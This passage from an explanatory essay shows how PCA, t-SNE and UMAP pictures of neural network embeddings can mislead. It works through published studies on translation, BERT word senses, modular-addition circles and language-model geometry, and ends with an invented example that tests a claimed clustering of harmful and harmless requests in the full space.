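To compare real training paths with random ones, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a version of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, and recorded 1,500 consecutive steps from the middle of training. The path's curves along its principal components looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component had more variance. The extra variance suggests a steady drift in one direction, which the arch alone could not have shown. The similarity does not mean that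 training is random, since the network learned to classify images.

Once a much simpler linear model had nearly finished learning, its path instead resembled a random walk with a constant pull towards a central point. Such a walk first moves away from the centre like any other, then wanders at a roughly fixed distance from it, and the smooth curves gradually give way to noise. A path that has settled therefore need not show an arch, so the presence of one is weak evidence about how far training has progressed.

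### Phantom oscillations

Shinn (2023) found a similar effect in neuroscience recordings. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape at slightly different times.

The case of shifted signals is easy to work out. Suppose every recording contains a single bump b(t), but in each one the bump comes a little earlier or later, by an amount s. For small shifts,

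b(t − s) ≈ b(t) − s·b′(t) + ½s²·b″(t)

PCA subtracts the average recording, so most of the remaining variation is along b′, the slope of the bump. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so the first component looks like one cycle of a wave. The second component resembles b″, which changes sign once more than b′ does. The components look like waves even though no recording oscillates. Each recording's coordinates on the two components depend on s and s², so a plot of the recordings gives a parabola again.

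The same should happen to embeddings of items on a scale, such as years or positions in a sentence, if each coordinate responds smoothly to one part of the scale. Dyer and Kording also show three flat datasets with identical principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

### Telling a real curve from an artefact

The most direct control is to run PCA on artificial data that share the basic properties of the real data but lack the pattern of interest. For a training path, this could be a random walk with the same number of steps and the same step lengths. For smooth signals, it could be simulated signals that are equally smooth but do not oscillate. If the artificial data give the same curve and similar shares of variance, the curve is not evidence of anything beyond those basic properties. Shuffling the order of the points does not work as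 a control, because PCA ignores order and would plot the same points.

Distances in the full space can distinguish an arch from a loop. In the staircase, the first and last points are further apart than any other pair, even though they curve towards each other in the view. On a real loop, distances from a starting point grow up to halfway round and then shrink. Researchers have confirmed some circular representations in language models by intervention.

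The bend of an arch can also coincide with a real turning point. In a random walk, the bend always falls near the middle of the data, wherever the data begin and end. If a plot of 1,500 training steps bends at step 750, the user can leave out the first 500 steps and run PCA again. An artificial bend will move to about step 1,000, while a real change in the network's course will stay at step 750.

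## From a picture to what the network has learned

When a projection shows a circle or a set of clusters, people often write that the network has learned months, word senses or grammar. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The structure is in the embeddings | A measurement in the full space, ideally on held-out data | The projection method or its settings produced the pattern |
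| Training put it there | A comparison with an untrained network or an earlier stage of training | The pattern was already in the inputs, and random weights would have passed it on |
| The network uses it | An intervention that changes the output as predicted | Later layers ignore the pattern |

Pictures of trousers and shoes differ in their pixels, and a layer of random weights roughly preserves the distances between them, so an untrained network would also show clusters of clothes. A network may still use a pattern that was already in its inputs, and training may leave behind a pattern that the network no longer uses.

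### One representation for several languages

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) at Google used the Embedding Projector to look for a representation of meaning that several languages share. Their paper, *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, describes a single network that translates between many languages. An extra token at the start of each sentence sets the target language, and all languages share the rest of the network. Thorat, Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the Projector.

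The network could translate between two languages even if its training data never paired them, which is called zero-shot translation. One version, trained on English–Spanish and English–Portuguese pairs in both directions, translated Portuguese directly into Spanish with a BLEU score of 24.75, against 31.50 for a network trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the network had developed a form of interlingua, a representation of meaning that does not depend on the language.

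To look for it, they took a version of the network trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean pairs. They collected 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two languages, which gave 444 translations. At every step of a translation, the network combines what it has computed about the source sentence into a context vector of 1,024 numbers. The translations produced 9,978 of these vectors, which t-SNE arranged in three dimensions. The vectors from each translation formed a strand, and the strands for sentences with the same meaning mostly clustered together, whatever the languages. One cluster held the translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, from all three source languages.

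Since t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, the clusters are reasonable evidence that translations of the same sentence have similar context vectors. They are weaker evidence of an interlingua. To form these clusters, each sentence had to resemble its translations more than it resembled 73 other sentences, which is easy if the others are about different subjects. Some of the clustering may also come from shared word pieces rather than meaning. The stratosphere sentence contains "10km" and "50km", and Johnson and colleagues mention elsewhere that Japanese and Korean texts share many word pieces because numbers, dates and names often use the same characters.

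The translations suggest that any shared representation was incomplete. If the network represented meaning independently of language, it should translate directly between unrelated languages about as well as it does through English. A larger version, trained on 12 language pairs, scored 9.14 when translating directly from Spanish to Japanese and 18.00 when translating through English.

A second t-SNE picture looked quite different from the first. It came from a network trained only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish pairs and showed 459 translations of 153 sentences. One large region, separate from the translations in the two trained directions, contained mainly zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish. Other zero-shot translations lay among the translations in the trained directions.

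t-SNE could have exaggerated this separation, but Johnson and colleagues also measured distances in the full space. Two translations of a sentence may have different numbers of steps, so they drew a path through each sequence of vectors and compared the paths at evenly spaced points. The further a zero-shot translation was from a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction, the lower its BLEU score tended to be. The correlation was −0.42.

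This is better evidence than either picture, because it does not depend on t-SNE and it involves the network's output. However, a correlation of −0.42 means that distance accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in BLEU scores. The correlation also does not show that distance causes bad translations, since an unusual sentence could both produce unusual vectors and be hard to translate. A stronger test would be to move the zero-shot vectors towards the trained ones and check whether the translations improve.

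Johnson and colleagues did intervene on a different vector, the embedding of the token that sets the target language. They replaced it with a weighted average of the embeddings for two languages. The output usually switched from one language to the other at roughly equal weights, and only sometimes mixed them. As the weight shifted from Russian to Belarusian, the output passed through Ukrainian. The experiment shows that the network uses this embedding's position to choose the output language, but it does not test for an interlingua.

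The paper's abstract says that the analysis "hints at" a universal interlingua. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that visual interpretation shows a form of interlingua between all the language pairs involved. The abstract's wording is fair, but the second picture contradicts the claim in the conclusion.

### Word senses in BERT

BERT's vectors depend on context, so a word such as "die" has a different vector in every sentence. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, built a program that finds 1,000 sentences containing a given word in the introductions of Wikipedia articles, collects BERT's vectors for that word and draws them with UMAP. For "die", the picture showed three well-separated clusters, each for a different meaning of the word. Within one cluster, the sentences seemed to be ordered by the number of people dying.

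Coenen and colleagues also tested the embeddings directly. They averaged the vectors for each word sense in a set of labelled training sentences, then assigned each word in a separate test set to the sense with the nearest average. If a word did not occur in the training sentences, they assigned it its most frequent sense. This classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 71.1. Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 64.8, and the same method with ELMo, an older language model, scored 70.1.

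The test used held-out sentences and all 768 dimensions, so it supports the claim that the embeddings contain information about word senses. But the classifier closed only about 18 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The clean clusters for "die" are therefore a poor guide to how well BERT separates the senses of an average word, which are often more alike. The classifier also did not test whether the vectors follow the number of deaths, so the picture is the only evidence for that pattern.

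Coenen and colleagues then asked whether a few dimensions hold most of the information about word senses. They trained a linear map to bring vectors with the same sense closer together, and compared it with a random map of the same size. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after applying each map.

| Dimensions after the map | Trained map | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26% | 70.74% |
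| 128 | 71.21% | 69.56% |
| 32 | 68.01% | 64.62% |
| 16 | 65.34% | 61.01% |

Accuracy hardly falls when the trained map reduces the data to 128 dimensions, but 128 random directions do nearly as well, because random maps roughly preserve distances. The 128-dimension result is therefore not strong evidence of a special subspace for word senses. The trained map has a larger advantage at 16 and 32 dimensions, where accuracy has already dropped. Overall, the results give some evidence of a subspace, but less than the left-hand column alone suggests.

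Another experiment changed the context of a word and measured how its vector moved. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, for example "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the last layer, the word's vector was closer to the average for the wrong sense in 2.43 per cent of the original sentences and 8.23 per cent of the joined ones. Joining a random sentence did not have this effect. (These error rates look far better than the classifier's because there were only two senses to choose from. The average for each sense covered all its occurrences, apparently including the sentence under test.)

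The experiment confirms that context moves the vectors in the expected direction. It does not show that BERT uses the position of a word's vector to make predictions, because it measured how changing the input affected the vector, not the output. One could test this by moving the vector from one sense to the other and checking whether BERT's predictions for nearby words change to match.

Some clustering by sense could appear even before training. BERT starts with the same vector for "die" in every sentence, apart from information about position, so the differences between its later vectors must come from the surrounding words. An untrained network also mixes in information from those words, and sentences that use a word in the same sense tend to share other words.

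A picture of a word's senses can depend heavily on the projection. *LayerFlow* (2025) describes an expert who examined BERT's vectors for the word "strike" in two middle layers. A version of UMAP that aligns the layouts of successive layers showed three distinct clusters, but PCA did not. Either picture could be misleading, since UMAP can exaggerate clusters and PCA can hide them. For the word "post", the expert compared the clusters in the layout with clusters in the full space, which is a more useful check than comparing two projections.

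### Sentence trees

Coenen and colleagues also drew pictures of grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Hewitt and Manning had earlier found a linear map that transforms BERT's vectors so that the squared distance between two words is close to the number of links between them in the tree.

Coenen and colleagues explain why squared distances suit a tree. The first word can go anywhere, and each later word goes one unit away from the word it depends on, in a direction at right angles to all the earlier directions. Two words m links apart are then separated by m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is exactly m. The four-point staircase that PCA drew as a U is the same construction for a tree without branches. In a high-dimensional space, random directions work almost as well, as they do for random walks.

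They compared PCA views of BERT's trees with views of this ideal tree, a tree built from random directions, and completely random points. BERT's trees clearly resembled the first two. The random points were a sensible control, but BERT's vectors had first gone through the linear map, which earlier researchers had fitted to produce tree-like distances. The pictures therefore show that a linear map can recover the tree from BERT's vectors, not that the vectors form a tree without it.

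### Numbers on a circle

The most complete evidence for a structure seen in a projection comes from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that networks learning such tasks can first memorise the training examples and only much later start answering new ones correctly. This delayed success is called grokking.

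In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100 per cent, but accuracy on the others rose to near 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

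The network has an embedding of 128 numbers for each number it adds. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to break the embeddings down into waves that repeat as the number increases. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable strength. Each frequency k puts the numbers on a circle, with a at the position

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113

The network then adds two numbers by adding their angles. It computes

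cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and a similar expression for sin w(a + b). From these it gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is too large by 8 scores 1.4.

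Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The matrix that turns the activity of the last hidden layer into scores for the answers consisted almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55 per cent. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Replacing the network's scores with this sum reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

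They also found that removing the five main frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the others improved it slightly. This shows that the network uses the circles, which no picture of the embeddings could show. The sixth frequency, by contrast, is clearly present in the embeddings, but later parts of the network hardly use it.

There is also good evidence that training created the circles. The network receives each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, so the numbers are all equally far apart and the input has no order for random weights to pass on. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the circular mechanism grew gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers. So for a while the network contained a working method for new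 pairs but still answered most of them incorrectly.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the particular frequencies a network learns to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some features an advantage and those features come to dominate during training.

### Similar circles, different algorithms

Even a confirmed circle does not show how the network combines two positions on it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a small transformer to add numbers modulo 59. One used ordinary attention, which computes how strongly to combine information from different tokens. The other combined that information in fixed proportions. In both, the embeddings usually formed a circle when plotted on their first two principal components.

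The numbers on these circles are rarely in numerical order. One circle had a frequency of 17, so 1 was 17/59 of the way round from 0. In one direction from 0, the first numbers were 7, 14 and 21. A viewer who coloured the dots by size would see the ring but no obvious order along it.

Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. It requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which ordinary attention makes possible. They argued that the version with fixed attention uses a different method, the Pizza, which begins by averaging the two embeddings:

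½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 10 + 6 all give 4. The midpoint for 2 and 2 is on the circle itself, at 60 degrees. The midpoint for 1 and 3 is in the same direction but only 87% of the way out, and the midpoint for 10 and 6 is halfway out in the opposite direction. The network then has to find the line, which it can do with absolute values instead of multiplication.

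The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. So a network using the Pizza should be less confident when it adds numbers that are far apart on a circle, while one using the Clock should not.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
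|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of changing either input | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if confidence depends on the difference between the inputs, near 1 if it does not) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first six principal components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement distinguishes the two methods because the Pizza's output depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other.

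Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time and removed the rest of the embeddings. The network with fixed attention then answered only 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly, and it always failed when the inputs differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza method predicts. On three such circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

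Some of the circles visible in the trained network's embeddings had little effect on its answers. The three main circles each had a companion on which numbers from opposite sides of the main circle were neighbours. For example, 0 and 33 are almost opposite on the circle with a frequency of 17 but next to each other on its companion. Each companion could therefore correct the main circle's weak spot. But the network reached 99.7 per cent accuracy with only the main circles, and 16.7 per cent with only the companions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions helped early in training and that the network later stopped using them.

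### A dispute about the algorithm

Later researchers rejected the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposed one general algorithm for all networks that learn modular addition. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the two kinds of network represent sums in the same way. Part of their evidence is a PCA picture of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza.

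They grouped the neurons in the layer after attention by frequency and applied PCA to the inputs to one group. If a network uses the Clock, all pairs of numbers with the same sum should land on the same point, and the points should form a circle. If it simply adds the embeddings, as the Pizza does, pairs with the same sum should land at different distances from the centre and fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance.

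A short calculation shows where a disc comes from. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the input to each neuron as a sum of two waves, one for each number. If both waves have the same shift φ, the input is

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ) = cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on the circle. The brackets do not depend on φ, so every neuron in the group uses the same two values, which are the coordinates of the two embeddings added together. If the two shifts are independent, four values are necessary, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in a network that received the two embeddings side by side, with four components that each held about 25 per cent of the variance. This was an important control, because it showed that their method does not turn every network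 into a disc.

This is a good use of PCA because the view keeps nearly all the variance, a formula predicts its shape, and another network gives a different result. The remaining 1 per cent could still matter, since variance is a poor measure of importance. The picture also describes only one layer, while Zhong and colleagues measured how the whole network responds to its inputs. The two kinds of network clearly differ by those measurements, so a shared disc in one layer does not show that everything after it is the same.

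Both sides accept that the embeddings form circles and that the networks use them. They disagree about the calculation that follows, which cannot be determined from a picture of the embeddings.

### Helices in language models

Larger language models are harder to analyse in this way, and much recent work still begins with pictures. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used PCA and UMAP to examine vectors from many points inside GPT-2 and LLaMa. One finding was that GPT-2's positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text, form a helix.

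The model learns a separate vector for each position, and the positions have no order in the input, so training must have shaped these embeddings. It is less certain that the model represents position as something that repeats, because PCA produces waves from smoothly changing vectors, and together these waves can look like a helix. To show that the model uses the helix, one would have to move a token's positional embedding along it and check whether the model treats the token as if it were at a different position.

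Ning and colleagues also found that the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separate clearly in the middle of both models. This could have several causes, including differences in how the two types compute their outputs. Comparing the trained models with untrained copies would help show how much of the separation comes from training.

### The rainbow serpent

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) defend a UMAP picture in more detail than most. They studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another. Each token in its context gets a vector of 16 numbers, one for each head. These numbers, called susceptibilities, measure how the error on that token changes, compared with the average error, when the head's weights vary slightly. They are not the network's own embeddings.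 A negative number suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive number suggests that it makes the token less likely.

UMAP arranged 260,000 such vectors in a long, thin shape that Wang and colleagues call the rainbow serpent. Colouring the tokens by type, such as word endings, numbers and spaces, produced stripes along the body. Tokens that followed a long run of spaces formed a "spacing fin".

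Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP distorts distances and density, and cite Chari and Pachter's criticism. They argue that their findings are not artefacts because the patterns are large-scale and depend on which points are close together, both in the picture and in the full space. To rule out the effects of one setting, they varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only what appeared in every picture. They also trained three more networks from different starting weights, and all three had similar stripes and a fin.

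These checks rule out a lucky setting or a single unusual network, but not a distortion that UMAP produces every time. The argument therefore still depends on the points being close in the full space. Measuring neighbour recall for the tokens in the fin would test this directly.

Wang and colleagues give some evidence from the full space. The serpent is long because the first principal component holds 95 per cent of the variance. The average susceptibilities of spaces also change steadily with the number of spaces before them. The fin was not visible in the first three components, and they conclude that later components hold the information that separates it. That is plausible, but the evidence for a distinct fin therefore comes mainly from UMAP.

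The case that training created the patterns is stronger. After 900 of 50,000 training steps, the tokens showed little separation by type, and the stripes appeared between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The network also developed its induction circuit in that period. This is a group of heads, already identified by other methods in earlier studies, that continues repeated sequences. These heads stand out in the second principal component, which runs across the serpent from back to belly. Among tokens that continue a repeated sequence, this component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent, so UMAP is not the only evidence that the serpent widened.

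The meaning of the fin is less clear. The abstract describes it as a structure "dedicated to counting space tokens", while the main text says more cautiously that the network seems to develop a way to distinguish and count them, and that a full explanation is still missing. The same gradient could arise without any counting if the network gave a higher probability to another space as the run grew longer. Changing the heads involved and testing predictions after runs of different lengths could help separate the two explanations.

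### Measuring first, drawing second

A safer approach is to compute everything in the full space and use pictures only as illustrations. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with models that reason without writing out their steps. Each model produces six vectors of 768 numbers before it answers. The study follows these vectors through 8,792 school mathematics problems and compares two training methods, CODI and COCONUT.

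One measurement is the length of each move from one vector to the next. Another is the cosine of the angle between successive moves, which shows whether the model continues in the same direction or turns back. A third is the logarithm of the ratio of each move's length to the previous one's, which is positive when the moves are growing. Moves of lengths 1, 2 and 1, for example, give 0.69 and then −0.69. The values were negative throughout for CODI, while COCONUT had a sharp positive peak in the middle.

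None of these results can be an artefact of UMAP or t-SNE. They also depend on training, since adding a form of supervision called SIM-CoT removed COCONUT's peak and made CODI's moves shrink faster. But they do not show that the models explore several solutions or settle on one. Duraipandian and colleagues acknowledge that linking the measurements to reasoning would require causal tests.

The discussion follows the rule less strictly. Its claim that COCONUT and CODI use different reasoning strategies is based on two-dimensional plots, in which COCONUT's vectors spread out like a butterfly and CODI's formed two lobes. In another layout, COCONUT's first and last vectors were close together, which the study takes as a possible sign of a shortcut between them. The distance between those vectors in the full space would have been easy to compute. The UMAP layouts used only five neighbours, which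 makes false clusters more likely.

One conclusion in the discussion, that shorter paths lead to correct answers for CODI, conflicts with the measurements in the appendix. There, correct answers had slightly longer paths than wrong ones for both methods, with and without the added supervision.

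## How often projections are misread, and how to check one

Clear guides to the faults of t-SNE have been freely available since 2016, and guides to those of UMAP since 2019. Jeon and colleagues examined how researchers use the two methods in visual analytics papers. This field builds interactive graphics for exploring data, and its members should know projection methods better than most.

### Misuse in published papers

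Their search for papers from 2008 onwards returned 312, and they kept the 136 that used existing projection methods to show data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of these and UMAP in 31, although UMAP did not exist for the first ten years.

Two coders sorted the uses into seven tasks. In three, the analyst looks for clusters, outliers or a point's neighbours. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for these, based on earlier benchmarks and user studies. In the other four, the analyst measures the distance between points, the distance between clusters, the density of clusters, or how separate labelled classes are. For these they recommend PCA or MDS.

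Here, a paper misuses a method if it applies the method to an unsuitable task. t-SNE was misused most often, but UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Misuse of PCA and MDS was also common, at around 50 per cent, so UMAP's rate must be at least about that high.

These rates do not show how many conclusions were wrong, because the coders checked whether each method suited its task and did not reanalyse any data. In the Distill example with three clusters of 50 points, t-SNE at perplexity 50 showed the distances between clusters fairly well, yet reading those distances would count as misuse. Reading distances from a PCA view would count as correct even if the view kept only 6.6 per cent of the variance, as the view of the Wikipedia paragraphs did. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that settings matter too, but almost none of the papers reported them.

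The definition also makes a high rate likely, because someone who finds clusters in a picture often then compares the distances between them, and none of the four methods suits both tasks. This may explain why even PCA and MDS did so badly.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they left out papers from before 2016 and when they left out papers from before 2019. The two guides therefore did not end the misuse, though we can't tell from this comparison whether it would have been worse without them.

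Researchers gave no reason for their choice of method in 44 per cent of the papers. Others justified t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data but used it for a task where it is not. One paper called t-SNE stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is a reason to expect different pictures from different runs, since the score has many separate low points where a run can stop.

Researchers in other fields make different mistakes. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, most of which used PCA. The most common task was comparing clusters, which appeared in 46 papers. Some researchers read distances between clusters from projections made with methods that do not preserve those distances.

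Many researchers also treated visible separation as an informal statistical test. In one study, PCA could not clearly separate three species of turmeric plant, so the researchers switched to a method that uses the species labels and obtained three classes. Such a method, like a custom axis in the Embedding Projector, can separate groups that differ only by chance, so the result means little unless it is tested on held-out samples.

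Neither review gives a separate rate for pictures of neural network embeddings.

### Why the warnings have had little effect

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of projections to find out why misuse persists. Half came from visual analytics and half from other fields. Four knew of no methods other than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of them could hardly tell the three apart. Five had followed colleagues' recommendations. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT. Three chose UMAP partly because they feared reviewers would object to a less familiar method.

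Most worryingly, eight of the 12 respondents had adjusted settings by hand to get a picture that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated clusters, and four did so without understanding what the settings did. If data without clusters produced a convincing split at 5 per cent of settings, someone who tried 20 independent settings would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one such picture. The true chance would be lower because neighbouring settings give similar pictures, but a reader who sees only the chosen picture cannot allow for this risk.

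Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on projection methods. All eight had written papers addressing misuse of these methods, so it is unsurprising that they agreed it persists. Five blamed the polished software for t-SNE and UMAP, saying that people who want to try another method struggle to find a working program. Jeon and colleagues reply that many working programs for other methods exist but few people use them. Two experts suspected that people prefer pictures with well-separated clusters.

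With only 20 participants, the interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they suggest that another written guide would change little. Jeon and colleagues propose software that warns users about unsuitable settings while still letting them choose, but have not tested whether this would help.

### Whether papers should show these pictures

Some critics want projection plots kept out of papers. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploratory analysis, but one that easily misleads people who do not understand how it works.

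That distinction is reasonable because an analyst who notices an odd island can return to the data, while a reader usually has only the one picture the researchers chose. Even if a caption warns that the gaps mean nothing, readers still see them. The picture should not persuade anyone of a finding unless a test in the full space supports it, and in that case the paper can report the test, and the picture makes the finding more persuasive without adding evidence. Readers also can't see small errors in data preparation by looking at the picture. Irizarry reran his own example in February 2025, this time making sure that the UMAP program treated its input as distances.

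De Bodt and colleagues defend the use of projections for both exploration and communication. They compare exploring with a projection to using a microscope, which can reveal something nobody was looking for. Projections can expose duplicate samples, wrong labels and differences between batches of measurements. An unusually elongated shape, for instance, may mean someone accidentally included the sample numbers as a feature.

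De Bodt and colleagues compare a projection used for communication to a map. Readers rarely download a dataset, but a picture lets them examine its structure themselves. This partly answers the critics, because a test covers only the question the researchers asked, and a picture might also show a third group they never mentioned. De Bodt and colleagues add that clustering programs attract less criticism, although these programs also require subjective choices and arguably distort the data more, since they force every point into a category.

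The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. De Bodt and colleagues say that a two-dimensional picture should not support definitive scientific statements, and Damrich and Hamprecht want researchers to validate experimentally anything they learn from UMAP. They still disagree about whether readers can interpret the pictures correctly, and the interviews support the critics. But if papers left the pictures out, researchers would still use them to choose what to study, and readers would no longer see what had guided that choice, so it seems better to publish both the picture and the test of any finding drawn from it.

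For exploration, the review recommends choosing a distance measure that suits the data, trying several methods, and varying settings, such as perplexity, that bring out different features. Settings that only control the optimisation should usually stay at their defaults. Colouring the dots by information that the method did not use, such as the date or place of collection, can reveal why a group appears. Any later classification or clustering should use more than two dimensions to avoid picking up the distortions of the two-dimensional picture.

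### An invented claim

In this invented example, a paper shows a UMAP picture of 2,000 requests to a language model, half harmful and half harmless. They form two islands, one for each kind, and the paper claims that the model keeps harmful and harmless requests in separate clusters.

To test this claim, an analyst first has to state it without mentioning the picture. The model computes a vector for every token in every layer, so the analyst has to specify a token and a layer. An example is the last token of each request in layer 20, where each vector has 1,000 numbers. The analyst also has to choose a measure of distance, and Euclidean distance works if they standardise each dimension first so that a few large coordinates do not dominate.

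"Separate clusters" is still ambiguous. It could mean that the vectors contain enough information to tell the two kinds of request apart, which a classifier can test. It could also mean that requests of the same kind lie much closer to each other than to requests of the other kind, which the silhouette score measures.

These two tests can give very different answers. Suppose each kind of request forms a round Gaussian cloud with a spread of 1 in every dimension, and the centres are δ apart. The best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between them. Its accuracy is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than δ/2 standard deviations above the mean, or 97.7 per cent when δ is 4. Two points are typically √2000 apart if they come from the same cloud and √(2000 + δ²) apart if they do not, so the silhouette score is about

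1 − √(2000 / (2000 + δ²))

When δ is 4, the score is 0.004. A score of 0.5 would require the centres to be about 77 apart. A classifier can therefore tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even when the distances between vectors barely separate the two groups.

### Testing it in the full space

The analyst trains a linear classifier on 1,600 requests and keeps 400 for testing. Its accuracy on the training requests is useless as evidence, because a linear classifier in 1,000 dimensions can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 1,600 points.

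The choice of held-out requests matters too. Many of the harmful requests may share a fixed template, such as "Write a guide to", and the classifier could learn to recognise the template. The analyst therefore runs the test twice, first with a random split and then with whole topics and templates held out. Several controls use the same two splits.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new topics and templates |
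|---|---|---|
| Trained model's vectors | 98% | 84% |
| Trained model's vectors, shuffled labels | 67% | 51% |
| Untrained network's vectors | 90% | 61% |
| Counts of each word | 93% | 64% |
| Length of the request | 71% | 52% |

For the second row, the analyst assigns "harmful" and "harmless" to whole templates at random. These labels are meaningless, so accuracy should be about 50 per cent. With a random split it is 67 per cent, because the same templates appear in the training data and the classifier has learned their labels. The accuracies in the first column are therefore too high throughout. (Giving every request its own random label would have hidden this problem, since requests with the same template would then have had different labels.) With new topics and templates, accuracy falls to 51 per cent, which is within the range expected by chance for 400 requests, about 5 points either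 side of 50 per cent.

With a random split, the word counts, which use no network, come within 5 points of the trained model, so the 98 per cent could mostly reflect alarming words in the harmful requests. With new topics and templates, the trained model beats the word counts by 20 points and the untrained network by 23. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points, or somewhat more because requests on the same topic resemble one another. In this example, the vectors contain information about harm beyond vocabulary, and training helped to put it there.

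Other results would have led to other conclusions:

- If the trained model had also dropped to 64 per cent on new topics, its vectors would have offered no advantage over vocabulary, and the islands would probably have reflected words, topics or templates.
- If the word counts had also reached 84 per cent, these requests could not have settled the question. The analyst would need requests whose words point the wrong way, such as a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program or a harmful one in polite, everyday language.
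- If the untrained network had done as well as the trained one, the difference would already have been in the requests, and there would be no evidence that training had added to it.
- If the trained model had scored about 50 per cent even with a random split, UMAP would probably have created the islands. Before concluding that, the analyst should check each request's nearest neighbours in the full space, because a linear classifier can miss groups with a curved boundary.

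Length alone gives 71 per cent with a random split but almost nothing on new topics. The analyst can rule out length more firmly by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and repeating the test. Punctuation needs a separate check because the vectors come from the last token. If most harmful requests end with a full stop and most harmless ones with a question mark, the two islands may reflect only the punctuation.

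The silhouette score is 0.01 in the full space, against 0.55 in the UMAP plot. In 1,000 repeats with shuffled labels, no score exceeds 0.001, so the difference between the two kinds of request is real but tiny compared with the distances within each kind. UMAP created most of the visible gap. These results support the claim that the model distinguishes the requests, but not that it keeps them in separate clusters. A full-space score of 0.5 would have supported the original wording.

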